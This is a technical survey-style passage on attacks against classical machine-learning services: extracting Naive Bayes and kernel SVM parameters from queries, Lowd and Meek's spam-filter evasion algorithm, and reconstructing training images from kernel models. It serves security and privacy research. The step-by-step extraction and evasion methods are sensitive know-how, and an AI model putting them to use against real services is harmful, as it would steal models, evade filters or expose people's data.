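A Naive Bayes text classifier, such as the one in *Fast Privacy-Preserving Text Classification based on Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021), stores the logarithm of each class's probability and, for every word and class, the logarithms of the probabilities that the word occurs and that it doesn't. With two classes and $d$ features, the classifier has $2d+1$ parameters: the probability $\pi$ of class 1 and, for each feature $i$, the probabilities $p_{i1}$ and $p_{i0}$ that the feature is present in class 1 and in class 0.

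Dividing the formula for class 1 by the formula for class 0 cancels the rescaling step and leaves a product of ratios. Feature $i$ multiplies the odds by $a_i$ if it is present and by $b_i$ if it is absent, where

$$a_i = \frac{p_{i1}}{p_{i0}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{1-p_{i1}}{1-p_{i0}}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class 1}\mid x)}{P(\text{class 0}\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[x_i\log a_i + (1-x_i)\log b_i\big].$$

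Collecting the terms that contain $x_i$ gives the familiar form $w \cdot x + \beta$, with

$$w_i = \log\frac{a_i}{b_i}, \qquad \beta = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\log b_i.$$

An attacker can solve for these $d+1$ numbers with $d+1$ complete queries, which specify every feature. In the loan example, 80% of borrowers repay. Of repayers and defaulters, respectively, 60% and 30% have high income, and 20% and 60% have high debt. The odds of repayment are about 4.57 for an applicant with neither feature, 16 for one with only high income and 0.76 for one with only high debt. These three answers show the attacker that high income multiplies the odds by 3.5 and high debt divides them by 6. For an applicant with both, the copy computes odds of $4.57 \times 3.5 / 6 = 2.67$, or a probability of 72.7%, the same as the victim's answer.

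Other models would give the same answers. Suppose that 50% of repayers and two ninths of defaulters had high income, and that 78% of borrowers (32 in 41) repaid, with the debt figures unchanged. High income would still multiply the odds by 3.5, and all four possible applicants would get the same probabilities as before. For any feature $i$, we can choose any value of $p_{i0}$ between 0 and 1, set $p_{i1}$ to keep $a_i/b_i$ fixed, and adjust $\pi$ to offset the change in $b_i$.

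The weight $w_i$ is the log-odds of seeing feature $i$ in class 1 minus the log-odds of seeing it in class 0. No number of complete queries can separate these two terms, so $d$ parameters remain undetermined, 20 out of 41 for a model with 20 features.

A lender who wants free predictions loses nothing by this, since the copy is functionally equivalent on complete inputs. The missing numbers matter to someone who wants to know about the training data. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Training in Aggregation Scenarios* (2020) explains that training estimates each class's probability as its share of the training records, and also uses counts to estimate the probabilities for yes-or-no features. The missing numbers would therefore show that 60% of the service's past defaulters had high debts, while complete queries reveal only that high debt divides the odds by 6.

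### What incomplete queries add

Naive Bayes can easily handle incomplete queries. Within each class, the probabilities of a feature's presence and absence sum to one, so when its value is missing, the classifier can drop its factor from the product. Michigan Tech's course page *Naive Bayes Classifiers* describes this as multiplying by 1. R Documentation's *Naive Bayes Classifier* describes a function, from a package for the statistical language R, that omits missing features in this way and can return class probabilities. The argument below about what an attacker could learn from such a service is derived from the formula, not taken from a published experiment.

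A query with every feature left out returns the odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$, which give $\pi$. A query that specifies only that feature $i$ is present returns those odds multiplied by $a_i$, and one that specifies only that it is absent returns them multiplied by $b_i$. The attacker now has both factors, where complete queries gave only their ratio. For a single feature, dropping the index $i$, the definitions of $a$ and $b$ become two equations in two unknowns:

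$$p_1 = a\,p_0, \qquad 1-p_1 = b\,(1-p_0).$$

Substituting the first into the second gives $1 - a\,p_0 = b - b\,p_0$, and so

$$p_0 = \frac{1-b}{a-b}, \qquad p_1 = a\,p_0.$$

If a feature's presence multiplies the odds by 4 and its absence multiplies them by 0.25, then $p_0 = 0.75/3.75 = 0.2$ and $p_1 = 4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. For high debt in the loan model, $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2$, so the probability of high debt is 0.6 among defaulters and 0.2 among repayers. Extracting the whole model takes $2d+1$ queries, one per parameter, or 41 for a model with 20 features.

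This works only if the service drops the missing features. Tramèr and colleagues found that Amazon set them to zero instead. A Naive Bayes service that did the same would treat an omitted feature as absent, so an incomplete query would return the same answer as the complete query with zeros filled in and would add no information.

The attacker also needs precise values of $a$ and $b$. When a feature is equally common in both classes, both factors equal 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. When it is almost equally common, small errors in the factors cause much larger errors in the estimates. With $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.51$, the factors are 1.02 and 0.98, and misreading the second as 0.979 moves the estimate of $p_0$ from 0.50 to 0.512. The hardest probabilities to recover are therefore those of the features that affect predictions least. An implementation may also alter the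 stored probabilities before using them. By default, the R function replaces a probability of zero with 0.001, so an attacker would recover roughly 0.001 for a feature that never occurred in one class.

The method can fail for features with more than two values, even at perfect precision. Suppose type of employment has three values. Incomplete queries reveal the factor by which each value multiplies the odds, but the three probabilities within class 0 are unknown. Only two equations constrain them, because they must sum to one and so must the three for class 1. This leaves one degree of freedom. Each further class adds one equation, so incomplete queries can determine the probabilities of a feature with $t$ values only if there are at least $t$ classes.

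### Numeric features

For numeric features, the R function assumes that the values within each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ of their own. The model then has two means and two variances per feature, plus $\pi$, or $4d+1$ parameters. The logarithm of the density contains $-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, so a feature $x$ adds

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(x-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{(x-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}$$

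to the log-odds. Expanding the squares and adding up the features gives

$$\beta + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(u_j x_j^2 + v_j x_j\big), \qquad u_j = \frac{1}{2\sigma_{j0}^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_{j1}^2}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\mu_{j1}}{\sigma_{j1}^2} - \frac{\mu_{j0}}{\sigma_{j0}^2}.$$

The independence assumption rules out cross terms such as $x_1x_2$, because each feature enters through its own factor. This leaves $2d+1$ coefficients for $d$ features. With 20 features there are 41, compared with 231 for a general quadratic function. The scores are linear in these coefficients, so an attacker can find them by solving $2d+1$ equations, for instance by querying one starting input and then changing each feature in turn to two other values.

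When a feature has the same variance in both classes, $u_j$ is zero and the squared term disappears. If this holds for every feature, the log-odds are linear and all the methods for linear models apply, including Lowd and Meek's line searches.

When the classes have unequal variances, changing a single feature can cross the decision boundary twice. Suppose repayers and defaulters are equally common and both have a mean income of 50,000 dollars, but the standard deviation is 20,000 dollars for defaulters and 10,000 for repayers. If income is the only feature, the model predicts repayment between about 36,400 and 63,600 dollars and default outside that range. A line search upwards from the middle finds the upper threshold but gives no sign of the lower one. An attacker who knows that the model is Gaussian can still use labels to recover the coefficients, because each boundary point gives a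 linear equation in them. In general, $2d$ such points determine all the coefficients up to a common factor, which cannot be found from labels alone.

Incomplete queries, which leave out some features, can't recover every parameter of a two-class Gaussian model. Isolating one feature gives three numbers (the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x$ and a constant), but the feature has four parameters, a mean and a variance for each class. Suppose defaulters' incomes average 40,000 dollars and repayers' 60,000, both with variance 1 when income $x$ is measured in units of 10,000 dollars. Income then contributes $2x - 10$ to the log-odds of repayment. Averages of 30,000 and 70,000 with variance 2 give the same contribution, so no query could distinguish these two descriptions of the customers.

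Some implementations sort numeric values into intervals instead of using a bell curve. In *Non-interactive privacy-preserving naïve Bayes classifier from leveled fully homomorphic encryption*, Chen, Feng and colleagues split the range of each continuous feature into equal intervals. The log-odds are then constant within each interval and jump at its edges, so the attacker has to deal with a feature that takes several values rather than a curve.

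### Why yes-or-no features are hard with labels alone

Lowd and Meek's line searches depend on moving a feature by a chosen distance, which a yes-or-no feature doesn't allow. If flipping the feature doesn't change the label, its weight may be zero, or the input may be too far from the boundary for the flip to cross it. To prove that the weight isn't zero, the attacker needs a *sign witness*, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different labels.

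Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed pair takes only two queries, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a given list add up to exactly a target $t$. They use the numbers as the weights of a linear classifier with threshold $t$ and add one more feature with a weight between 0 and 1.

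Suppose three features have weights of 3, 5 and 9, an extra feature has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is 8. An input with the first two features scores exactly 8, which is not above the threshold, so its label is negative. Adding the extra feature raises the score to 8.5 and makes the label positive. If the threshold is 10 instead, no combination of 3, 5 and 9 reaches it exactly. The closest scores are 9 and 12, so adding 0.5 never changes the label and the extra feature is irrelevant. Determining whether the extra feature matters therefore amounts to solving the subset-sum problem.

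The difficulty is computational and remains even for someone who already knows the weights, but it is a worst case. Some yes-or-no rules are easy to recover, such as one that gives a positive label only when certain features are present and certain others absent. An attacker who starts from a positive input can recover such a rule exactly in $d$ queries by flipping each feature in turn and seeing which flips change the label. The theorem also doesn't rule out a good approximate copy, because retraining doesn't need to establish whether each feature ever matters. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, some of which used data with largely yes-or-no features, retraining produced close copies of linear models from labels.

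### Disguising a message without copying the filter

A spammer doesn't need every weight. Lowd and Meek considered one who has a spam message that the filter blocks and wants to change as few words as possible to get it through, with every added or removed word costing the same. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and treats it as a disguised version of the spam with a great many changes. It then shortens the list of changes in two ways:

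1. It undoes a single change if the message still gets through.
2. It replaces two changes with one new change if the message still gets through.

It repeats both until neither helps. The final message needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise.

Suppose the spam's score must fall by 10 points, and the current disguise changes five words worth 2 points each. Undoing any one of them leaves a reduction of only 8 points, so the first step fails. But two other words are worth 5 points each. Swapping two of the old changes for one of these gives four changes worth 11 points, and a second swap gives three changes worth 12. Undoing the last 2-point change then leaves two changes worth exactly 10.

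The proof of the guarantee generalises this example. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its changes would be worth, on average, more than twice as much as the current ones. Its best change would outweigh the two weakest current changes, so the second step would find a swap. The proof requires all changes to have the same cost, and Lowd and Meek give no such guarantee for unequal costs.

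They tested the method on two spam filters, a Naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which is another kind of linear classifier. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had received and labelled as spam or legitimate. The messages yielded almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though the volunteers' inconsistent labelling partly inflated this rate.

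The simulated spammer didn't know all the features and could change only words from one of three lists: about 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, using a version of the algorithm that skipped unnecessary tests but kept the guarantee.

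| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
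| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The typical disguise changed between 10% and 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more, both well below the 100% that the theorem allows. The attack's weakness is the number of queries it needs. In this scenario each query is an email to a test account behind the filter, so the median attack with the dictionary would mean sending 261,000 messages to disguise one. The shorter lists cut that by about nine tenths but required roughly ten more changed words. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that knowledge of the domain could make it much more efficient.

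Naive Bayes was harder to attack than the maximum entropy model. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the maximum entropy model having more large weights, so a few well-chosen words were enough to change its classification and the algorithm had fewer changes to test.

These figures exclude the 16.3% of Naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that could not start because the attacker found no sign witness for any feature while turning one starting message into the other. The attacker could swap only words in the body of the email, and other features sometimes decided the label. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually avoid this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

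Feedback from the filter, or some other knowledge of its weights, makes it much easier for a spammer to evade it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews work in which Lowd and Meek added words to spam. Without querying the filter, they failed to get spam past a Naive Bayes filter with random or common words but succeeded with words more typical of legitimate mail. Two attacks that used the filter's responses were very effective.

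The Hotmail experiment is evasion with partial knowledge. The attacker ends up with one message that gets through the filter and a record of which word changes helped it. The attacker hasn't estimated the filter's weights and has no model that would label other emails, so the results include no fidelity figure to compare with those of extraction attacks.

### Later attacks

Very few later attacks exploit the Naive Bayes formula. A clear example is the substitution-then-comparison attack, which Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2018) describe as easy to perform and difficult to detect. Their paper, *Privacy-preserving Naive Bayes classifiers secure against the substitution-then-comparison attack*, considers a service in which neither the user nor the server wants to reveal private data to the other. The attack's name suggests that a user changes part of an input and compares the answers. If the user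 can see scores, two complete queries that differ in one yes-or-no feature give that feature's weight, as the log-odds derivation shows. The paper's main contribution is a protocol that resists the attack.

Encryption alone does not prevent model stealing. Chen and colleagues built a service that classifies encrypted inputs and returns an encrypted class label that only the client can read. Their definition of security requires that anything the client can compute from the exchange, it could also compute from its own input and output. A model-stealing attacker uses only these inputs and outputs, collected over many queries, so a protocol can satisfy the definition and still let an attacker train a copy of the model on the returned labels.

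No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to be designed specifically for Naive Bayes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes specialised attacks in its classification, but these target text, vision and graph models. However, a 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists Naive Bayes among the methods that attacks target most often. It also notes that the vast majority of work concerns training a substitute model. Such attacks don't need the victim's formula. For example, Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin used deep learning to copy a Naive Bayes model.

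The shortage of specialised attacks is weak evidence that Naive Bayes is safe. Equation solving already works on the model when a service returns precise scores, and retraining on returned labels can produce an approximate copy. Naive Bayes models also take little computation to train, which probably gives attackers and researchers less reason to develop specialised attacks.

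## Support vector machines with kernels

A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel applies a linear rule to a finite list of terms, so an attacker can solve for the rule from labels alone. With an RBF kernel the list is infinite, so attackers who see only labels train a new model on those labels instead. An attacker who sees numerical outputs can sometimes also recover the training examples stored in the model.

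### Polynomial kernels

For two features, multiplying out the quadratic kernel gives

$$(x \cdot x' + 1)^2 = x_1^2x_1'^2 + x_2^2x_2'^2 + 2x_1x_2\,x_1'x_2' + 2x_1x_1' + 2x_2x_2' + 1.$$

Every term pairs a quantity computed from $x$ with the same quantity computed from $x'$. The kernel is therefore an ordinary dot product, $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, between the expanded inputs

$$\phi(x) = \big(x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\; \sqrt2\,x_1,\; \sqrt2\,x_2,\; 1\big).$$

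The function $\phi$ is the kernel's *feature map*. Putting it into the formula of the support vector machine gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i K(x,x_i)+\beta = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big)\cdot\phi(x)+\beta.$$

The bracket is a list of six numbers, however many support vectors the model has. With $\beta$ and the factors $\sqrt2$ absorbed into the coefficients, the decision boundary is the curve

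$$c_1x_1^2 + c_2x_2^2 + c_3x_1x_2 + c_4x_1 + c_5x_2 + c_6 = 0.$$

Multiplying all six coefficients by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so the attacker needs only the five ratios between them. Each boundary point gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so five points are enough if no four of them lie on a straight line.

Suppose the loan service approves an applicant when $x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - 4$ is positive. The income it requires rises with debt, from 20,000 dollars for someone with no debts to 40,000 for someone who owes 30,000. The attacker knows that the kernel is quadratic and uses line searches to find five boundary points: $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(4,3)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Some of these have negative incomes or debts, so the attack works only if the service accepts arbitrary inputs.

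- The points $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ give $4c_1 + 2c_4 + c_6 = 0$ and $4c_1 - 2c_4 + c_6 = 0$. Hence $c_4 = 0$ and $c_6 = -4c_1$.
- Subtracting the equation for $(-1,3)$ from the one for $(4,3)$ leaves $15c_1 + 15c_3 = 0$, so $c_3 = -c_1$. Either equation then reduces to $9c_2 + 3c_5 = 0$.
- The point $(1,-3)$ gives $9c_2 - 3c_5 = 0$, so $c_2$ and $c_5$ are both zero.

Setting $c_1 = 1$ gives the victim's curve, and the label of any point off the curve shows which side is approved. A line search over a range of 10 units takes 14 queries to reach a precision of 0.001, so finding all five points takes about 70.

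The number of queries needed rises quickly with more features or a higher degree. A polynomial kernel of degree $p$ over $d$ features has $\binom{d+p}{p}$ coefficients, including the constant. With 20 features, that is 231 coefficients at degree two and 1,771 at degree three. With the 112 features of the mushroom data that Tramèr and colleagues used, it is 6,441 at degree two and 246,905 at degree three. At 14 queries per boundary point, the quadratic model for the mushroom data would take about 90,000 queries, which would cost 45 dollars at Google's minimum price.

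### Queries that no input can produce

Tramèr and colleagues present the polynomial-kernel case as a simple extension of Lowd and Meek's attack. The victim model is a linear classifier in the expanded feature space, so the attack should recover its weights if the attacker can compute both the feature map and its inverse. The attacker needs the inverse to convert queries planned in the expanded space into inputs in the original space, which are the only ones the service accepts.

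Most points in the expanded space, however, have no inverse. Lowd and Meek's searches change one feature and hold the rest fixed. An applicant at $(3,1)$ has a squared income of 9, and a search along that feature alone might next try a squared income of 8 with the income still at 3, which no applicant can have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that the learning algorithm is unsound unless every query planned in the expanded space is guaranteed to be "realizable", meaning that some real input maps to it.

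The five-point calculation avoids the problem because its line searches run between ordinary inputs, and the attacker uses the expanded features only afterwards, to write down the equations. An attacker can therefore recover a polynomial boundary from labels, although Lowd and Meek's one-feature-at-a-time procedure doesn't carry over without changes. Tramèr and colleagues argued for the extension without testing it, so it is less clear how well the calculation works with hundreds of coefficients. Products of features can be nearly redundant, in which case a small error in a boundary point causes a large error in the coefficients.

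### Why the RBF kernel calls for retraining

With one feature, the RBF kernel expands into

$$e^{-\gamma(x-x')^2} = e^{-\gamma x^2}\,e^{-\gamma x'^2}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(2\gamma)^k}{k!}\,x^k x'^k.$$

Each power of $x$ in the infinite series contributes a separate feature. The victim's rule is still linear in these features, but it has infinitely many coefficients, and no finite number of linear equations can determine them all. The later terms shrink fast, so an attacker could drop them. Tramèr and colleagues tried approximating the feature map and found that adaptive retraining worked better.

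A victim with $t$ support vectors in $d$ dimensions is fully described by $t$ weights, $td$ coordinates and a threshold. These are hard to solve for because the coordinates appear inside exponentials, which makes the equations nonlinear, and because labels only let the attacker locate points where the decision function is zero. The attacker can avoid solving the equations by collecting labelled inputs and training a new RBF machine on them. The new machine's support vectors are some of the attacker's queries, so it can reproduce the victim's boundary without containing any of the victim's training records.

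On their six two-class data sets, Tramèr and colleagues compared the same three ways of choosing queries as for linear models, and found $\gamma$ by trying candidate values. Adaptive retraining again worked best, despite the curved boundary. At the largest budget, 2,050 queries on average, the copies gave the same output as the original models on more than 99% of inputs. Linear models had needed 827 queries for similar agreement. At Google's minimum price, the attack on the RBF machine would cost about a dollar.

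This budget equals the number of queries that Lowd and Meek's search uses on linear models, which is 50 for each parameter that a linear model would have on the same data. It is somewhat arbitrary for an RBF machine, because the complexity of the machine's boundary depends on $\gamma$ and the support vectors as well as on the number of features. If the victim has a large $\gamma$, its boundary can enclose small regions around individual training examples, and random queries could easily miss these regions.

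### Asking only about the least certain input

Chandrasekaran and colleagues modified adaptive retraining for kernels with infinite feature maps. Their version, extended adaptive training, works as follows:

1. The attacker queries a batch of random inputs and trains a first copy on the labels.
2. The attacker generates a set of random candidates and computes the copy's margin for each, meaning the number whose sign gives the label.
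3. The attacker queries only the candidate whose margin is closest to zero.
4. The attacker retrains the copy with the new label and goes back to the second step, until the query budget runs out.

If three candidates have margins of 1.4, $-0.2$ and $-0.9$, the attacker queries the one at $-0.2$, because the copy's label for it is the least certain. Generating and ranking candidates uses only the copy, so it requires no queries to the target model.

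The method assumes that the attacker knows the type of kernel and its settings, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues list as $C$ and $\eta$. The constant $C$ sets how heavily training penalises examples that lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In their training formula, however, $\eta$ is the size of those violations, which training itself determines. The most important setting for an RBF copy is $\gamma$, because it appears in the prediction formula, and the researchers resort to trying candidate values for it. An attacker has less need to match $C$, which affects the parameters the victim model learns but not how it computes a prediction from them.

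They then ran the 2016 method again and compared it with their own:

| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Adaptive retraining: test accuracy | Extended version: queries | Extended version: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult income | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

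The percentages probably measure fidelity, since ordinary classifiers come nowhere near 98.5% accuracy on the true diagnoses in the diabetes data.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report an improvement by a factor of 5 to 224, but the comparison favours their method in two ways. On three of the four data sets, the extended version produced a worse copy. For mushrooms, the share of errors rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. The query counts for adaptive retraining, the 2016 method, also look like a budget fixed in advance. Each equals $100(d + 1) + 1$, where $d$ is the number of features. For mushrooms, this is $100 \times 113 + 1 = 11{,}301$. If the budget was fixed, adaptive retraining may have reached an error share of 5.5% on the mushroom data long before its last query.

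The adult income result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The data have 108 features, and 48 yes-or-no answers are too few to determine a detailed rule over that many. The victim model may have put nearly all the test inputs in one class, in which case even a copy that always predicted that class would agree with it most of the time.

The two papers also disagree about what the 2016 method does. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that it finds uncertain points by line search, which uses a query at every step. Tramèr and colleagues describe line-search retraining as a separate strategy, and say that adaptive retraining chooses its points with the copy alone. By their description, the 2016 method and the extended version differ mainly in how often the attacker retrains. The 2016 method sends a batch of queries in each round, while the extended version sends one, so the attacker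 can use all the earlier answers to choose each query. The extended version requires more computation because the attacker trains a new copy after each label.

### Numerical outputs and encrypted services

Support vector regression uses the same kernels but returns the sum itself instead of its sign. For a polynomial kernel this removes the need for line searches, because every answer is a linear equation in the coefficients. If the loan service returned the value of $x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - 4$, six queries would recover it:

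- At $(0,0)$ the answer is $-4$, which is the constant $c_6$.
- At $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ the answers are both $-3$, which gives $c_1 = 1$ and $c_4 = 0$.
- At $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ the answers are both $-4$, so $c_2$ and $c_5$ are zero.
- At $(1,1)$ the answer is $-4$, which leaves $c_3 = -1$.

The attacker now knows the scale of the coefficients as well as their ratios. With an RBF kernel, the equations are still non-linear, so the attacker has to solve them numerically or avoid them by retraining.

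Reith and colleagues used known and new attacks on support vector machines for classification and regression. Their targets included models trained on public data sets and the encrypted indoor-localisation service that they copied accurately with 854 queries. Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let two parties compute a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. Reith and colleagues claim more broadly that it doesn't keep a model private from its users.

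For support vector machines, such a service can use additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants without decrypting them. The server can then compute $w \cdot x + \beta$ from an encrypted $x$ and return an encrypted result that only the user can read. *PINFER* (Joye and Petitcolas, 2019) proposes such protocols for regression and classification, including support vector machines.

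As with encrypted Naive Bayes services, an attacker can extract the model even if such a protocol is secure, because extraction needs only the predictions. *Silently Learning your Support Vector Machines Models*, the TU Darmstadt outline of the bachelor's thesis that preceded the paper, describes these as attacks on the *ideal functionality*, the exchange of inputs for predictions that the protocol is built to provide. The attacker follows the protocol correctly but sends specially crafted queries.

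Encryption makes each query slower, since these protocols need far more computation and communication than an unprotected service. The effect on the attack is small when it needs few queries. The estimate of seven minutes for 854 queries comes to about half a second each. Encryption can also help the attacker, because it prevents the server from checking the inputs for suspicious patterns.

### Why kernel models expose training records

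The weights of a linear support vector machine are also a weighted sum of training examples, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. The sum mixes the examples together, so an attacker can't recover the incomes and debts of ten past applicants from the two weights of a loan model. A quadratic kernel on two features mixes the examples almost as thoroughly, into six numbers. An RBF kernel instead gives each support vector a separate bump in the model's output, centred on that training record.

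For example, suppose an RBF model has no threshold and a single support vector $x_1$, which is a past applicant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the service returns $e^{-0.5\|x-x_1\|^2}$. The logarithms of its answers at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $-8.5$, $-5$ and $-8$. If the applicant's income is $p$ and debts are $q$, both in tens of thousands of dollars, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ raises the logarithm by $0.5(2p-1)$, and moving from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ raises it by $0.5(2q-1)$. The observed increases are 3.5 and 0.5, so $p = 4$ and $q = 1$. An attacker can therefore learn from three queries that a past applicant earned 40,000 dollars and owed 10,000.

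With several support vectors, the logarithm no longer separates the terms, and the attacker has to search for records that reproduce the answers. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on *kernel logistic regression*, which replaces the linear score of each class with a kernel sum and converts the scores into probabilities. They chose it because, unlike a kernel support vector machine, it returns probabilities, although no prediction service offered it at the time.

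The target model classified 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and stored 20 randomly chosen training images. The 1,490 unknowns were the $20 \times 64 = 1{,}280$ pixel values, 200 weights (one for each pairing of a stored image with a class) and 10 thresholds. Each answer contained ten probabilities, so 5,000 queries gave 50,000 equations. The attacker knew how many images the model stored but nothing about their contents, and started from random noise. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusted all the unknowns to reduce the mismatch with the model's answers. This turned the noise into recognisable digits that resembled the stored ones.

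The attacker does not need to know the exact number of stored images. A guess that is too high can still fit the answers, because an extra image can get a weight of zero. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a guess that was far too low. They fitted a copy with only ten images to a second victim model that stored all 1,257 training images, using 10,000 equations in 750 unknowns. The recovered images looked like averages of the training images in each class. Such averages reveal much less about any one person, although they can still be sensitive if a class contains few people. In both cases, the evidence is a few side-by-side pictures, with no measure of how many records leaked or how precisely.

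### Reconstructing hundreds of images

Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) later quantified the leak in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*. They attacked kernel regression, support vector machines and kernel density estimation, which estimates how common different inputs are. Their attacker knows the kernel, sees the model's numerical outputs, and has a large supply of inputs that resemble the training data, such as public photographs. These inputs don't need labels.

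The attacker starts with $n$ random candidate images $\hat x_i$ and random weights $\hat\alpha_{i,c}$ for each of the $C$ outputs. After sending $m$ queries $z_j$ and recording the answers $f_c(z_j)$, the attacker uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{mC}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\alpha_{i,c}\,K(z_j,\hat x_i) - f_c(z_j)\Big)^2.$$

This is the average squared difference between the copy's outputs and the victim's. The attacker adjusts the images and the weights together, as in the 2016 experiment, and makes all the queries before the optimisation begins.

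A good match on the queries would mean little if different training sets could produce the same outputs. Barzilai and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the kernel is *strictly positive definite*, meaning that the table of similarities between any set of distinct points is a positive definite matrix, which always has an inverse. Suppose two kernel sums give the same output everywhere. Subtracting one from the other gives

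$$\sum_i b_i K(z,u_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where the $u_i$ are all the examples that occur in either sum. Setting $z$ to each $u_i$ in turn produces a system of linear equations whose matrix is the table of similarities. Since the matrix has an inverse, every $b_i$ must be zero. The two sums therefore contain the same examples with the same weights.

The RBF kernel and the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|}$, both meet this condition. The quadratic kernel on two features doesn't, because it has only six expanded features, so the table for any seven points has no inverse. With that kernel, different sets of past applicants can produce exactly the same loan model, and no attacker could tell which set was used to train it.

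According to the main theorem, suppose the attacker uses at least as many candidates as the victim has examples and sends more than $n(d+2)$ random queries. Then, with probability 1, any solution that matches all the answers exactly is the victim's function. The solution also contains every training example that has a non-zero weight. For kernels that meet a stronger smoothness condition everywhere, such as the RBF kernel, more than $n(d+1)$ queries are enough. Seven would be enough for an RBF loan model with two support vectors and no threshold. In principle, an attacker can therefore extract an RBF model exactly from numerical outputs, which is not possible with labels and retraining.

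The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find an exact solution. The search can get stuck in one of many poor solutions, and Barzilai and colleagues leave open how hard it is to reach a good one. The proof also assumes exact answers, so it doesn't cover a service that rounds its outputs.

In the experiments, each victim had 500 training images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, the theorem would require more than 1,537,000 queries, but the attack used 500,000. Barzilai and colleagues expected fewer to be enough because each query returns ten outputs that all depend on the same images. Counting equations and unknowns suggests about 154,000 queries. The reconstructed images improved as the number of queries grew, with no sharp threshold. At Google's minimum price, 500,000 queries would cost 250 dollars. The optimisation took about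 11 hours on one graphics processor.

To count successes, they paired training images with reconstructions when each was the other's nearest match. Because such pairs can still look quite different, they also counted how many had a structural dissimilarity below 0.3. This measure is 0 for identical images, and earlier work treated values under 0.3 as high quality. CelebA in the table is a collection of celebrity photographs.

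| Images | Victim | Training images matched | Matched with dissimilarity below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Regression, Laplace kernel | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regression, RBF kernel | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regression, cubic polynomial kernel | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| CelebA | Regression, Laplace kernel | 81.2% | 57.0% |
| CelebA | Regression, RBF kernel | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| CelebA | Support vector machine, Laplace kernel | 25.0% | 1.8% |
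| CelebA | Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 50.8% | 3.4% |

The cubic kernel leaked images even though polynomial kernels can mix their examples together. With 3,072 pixel values, it has about 4.8 billion expanded features, which is more than enough to keep 500 images from mixing. Searching for the images directly also avoids solving for 4.8 billion coefficients one by one, which would be infeasible.

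Support vector machines resisted the attack much better than regression on the celebrity photographs. Barzilai and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two on CIFAR-10, so the type of victim alone doesn't explain the gap. The cut-off of 0.3 exaggerates the gap somewhat. With the RBF kernel, the median dissimilarity was 0.381 for the support vector machine and 0.338 for regression, but the shares below the cut-off were 3.4% and 40.4%. The attack on support vector machines used the scores that the machine computes before choosing a class, so these results don't apply to a service that returns only labels.

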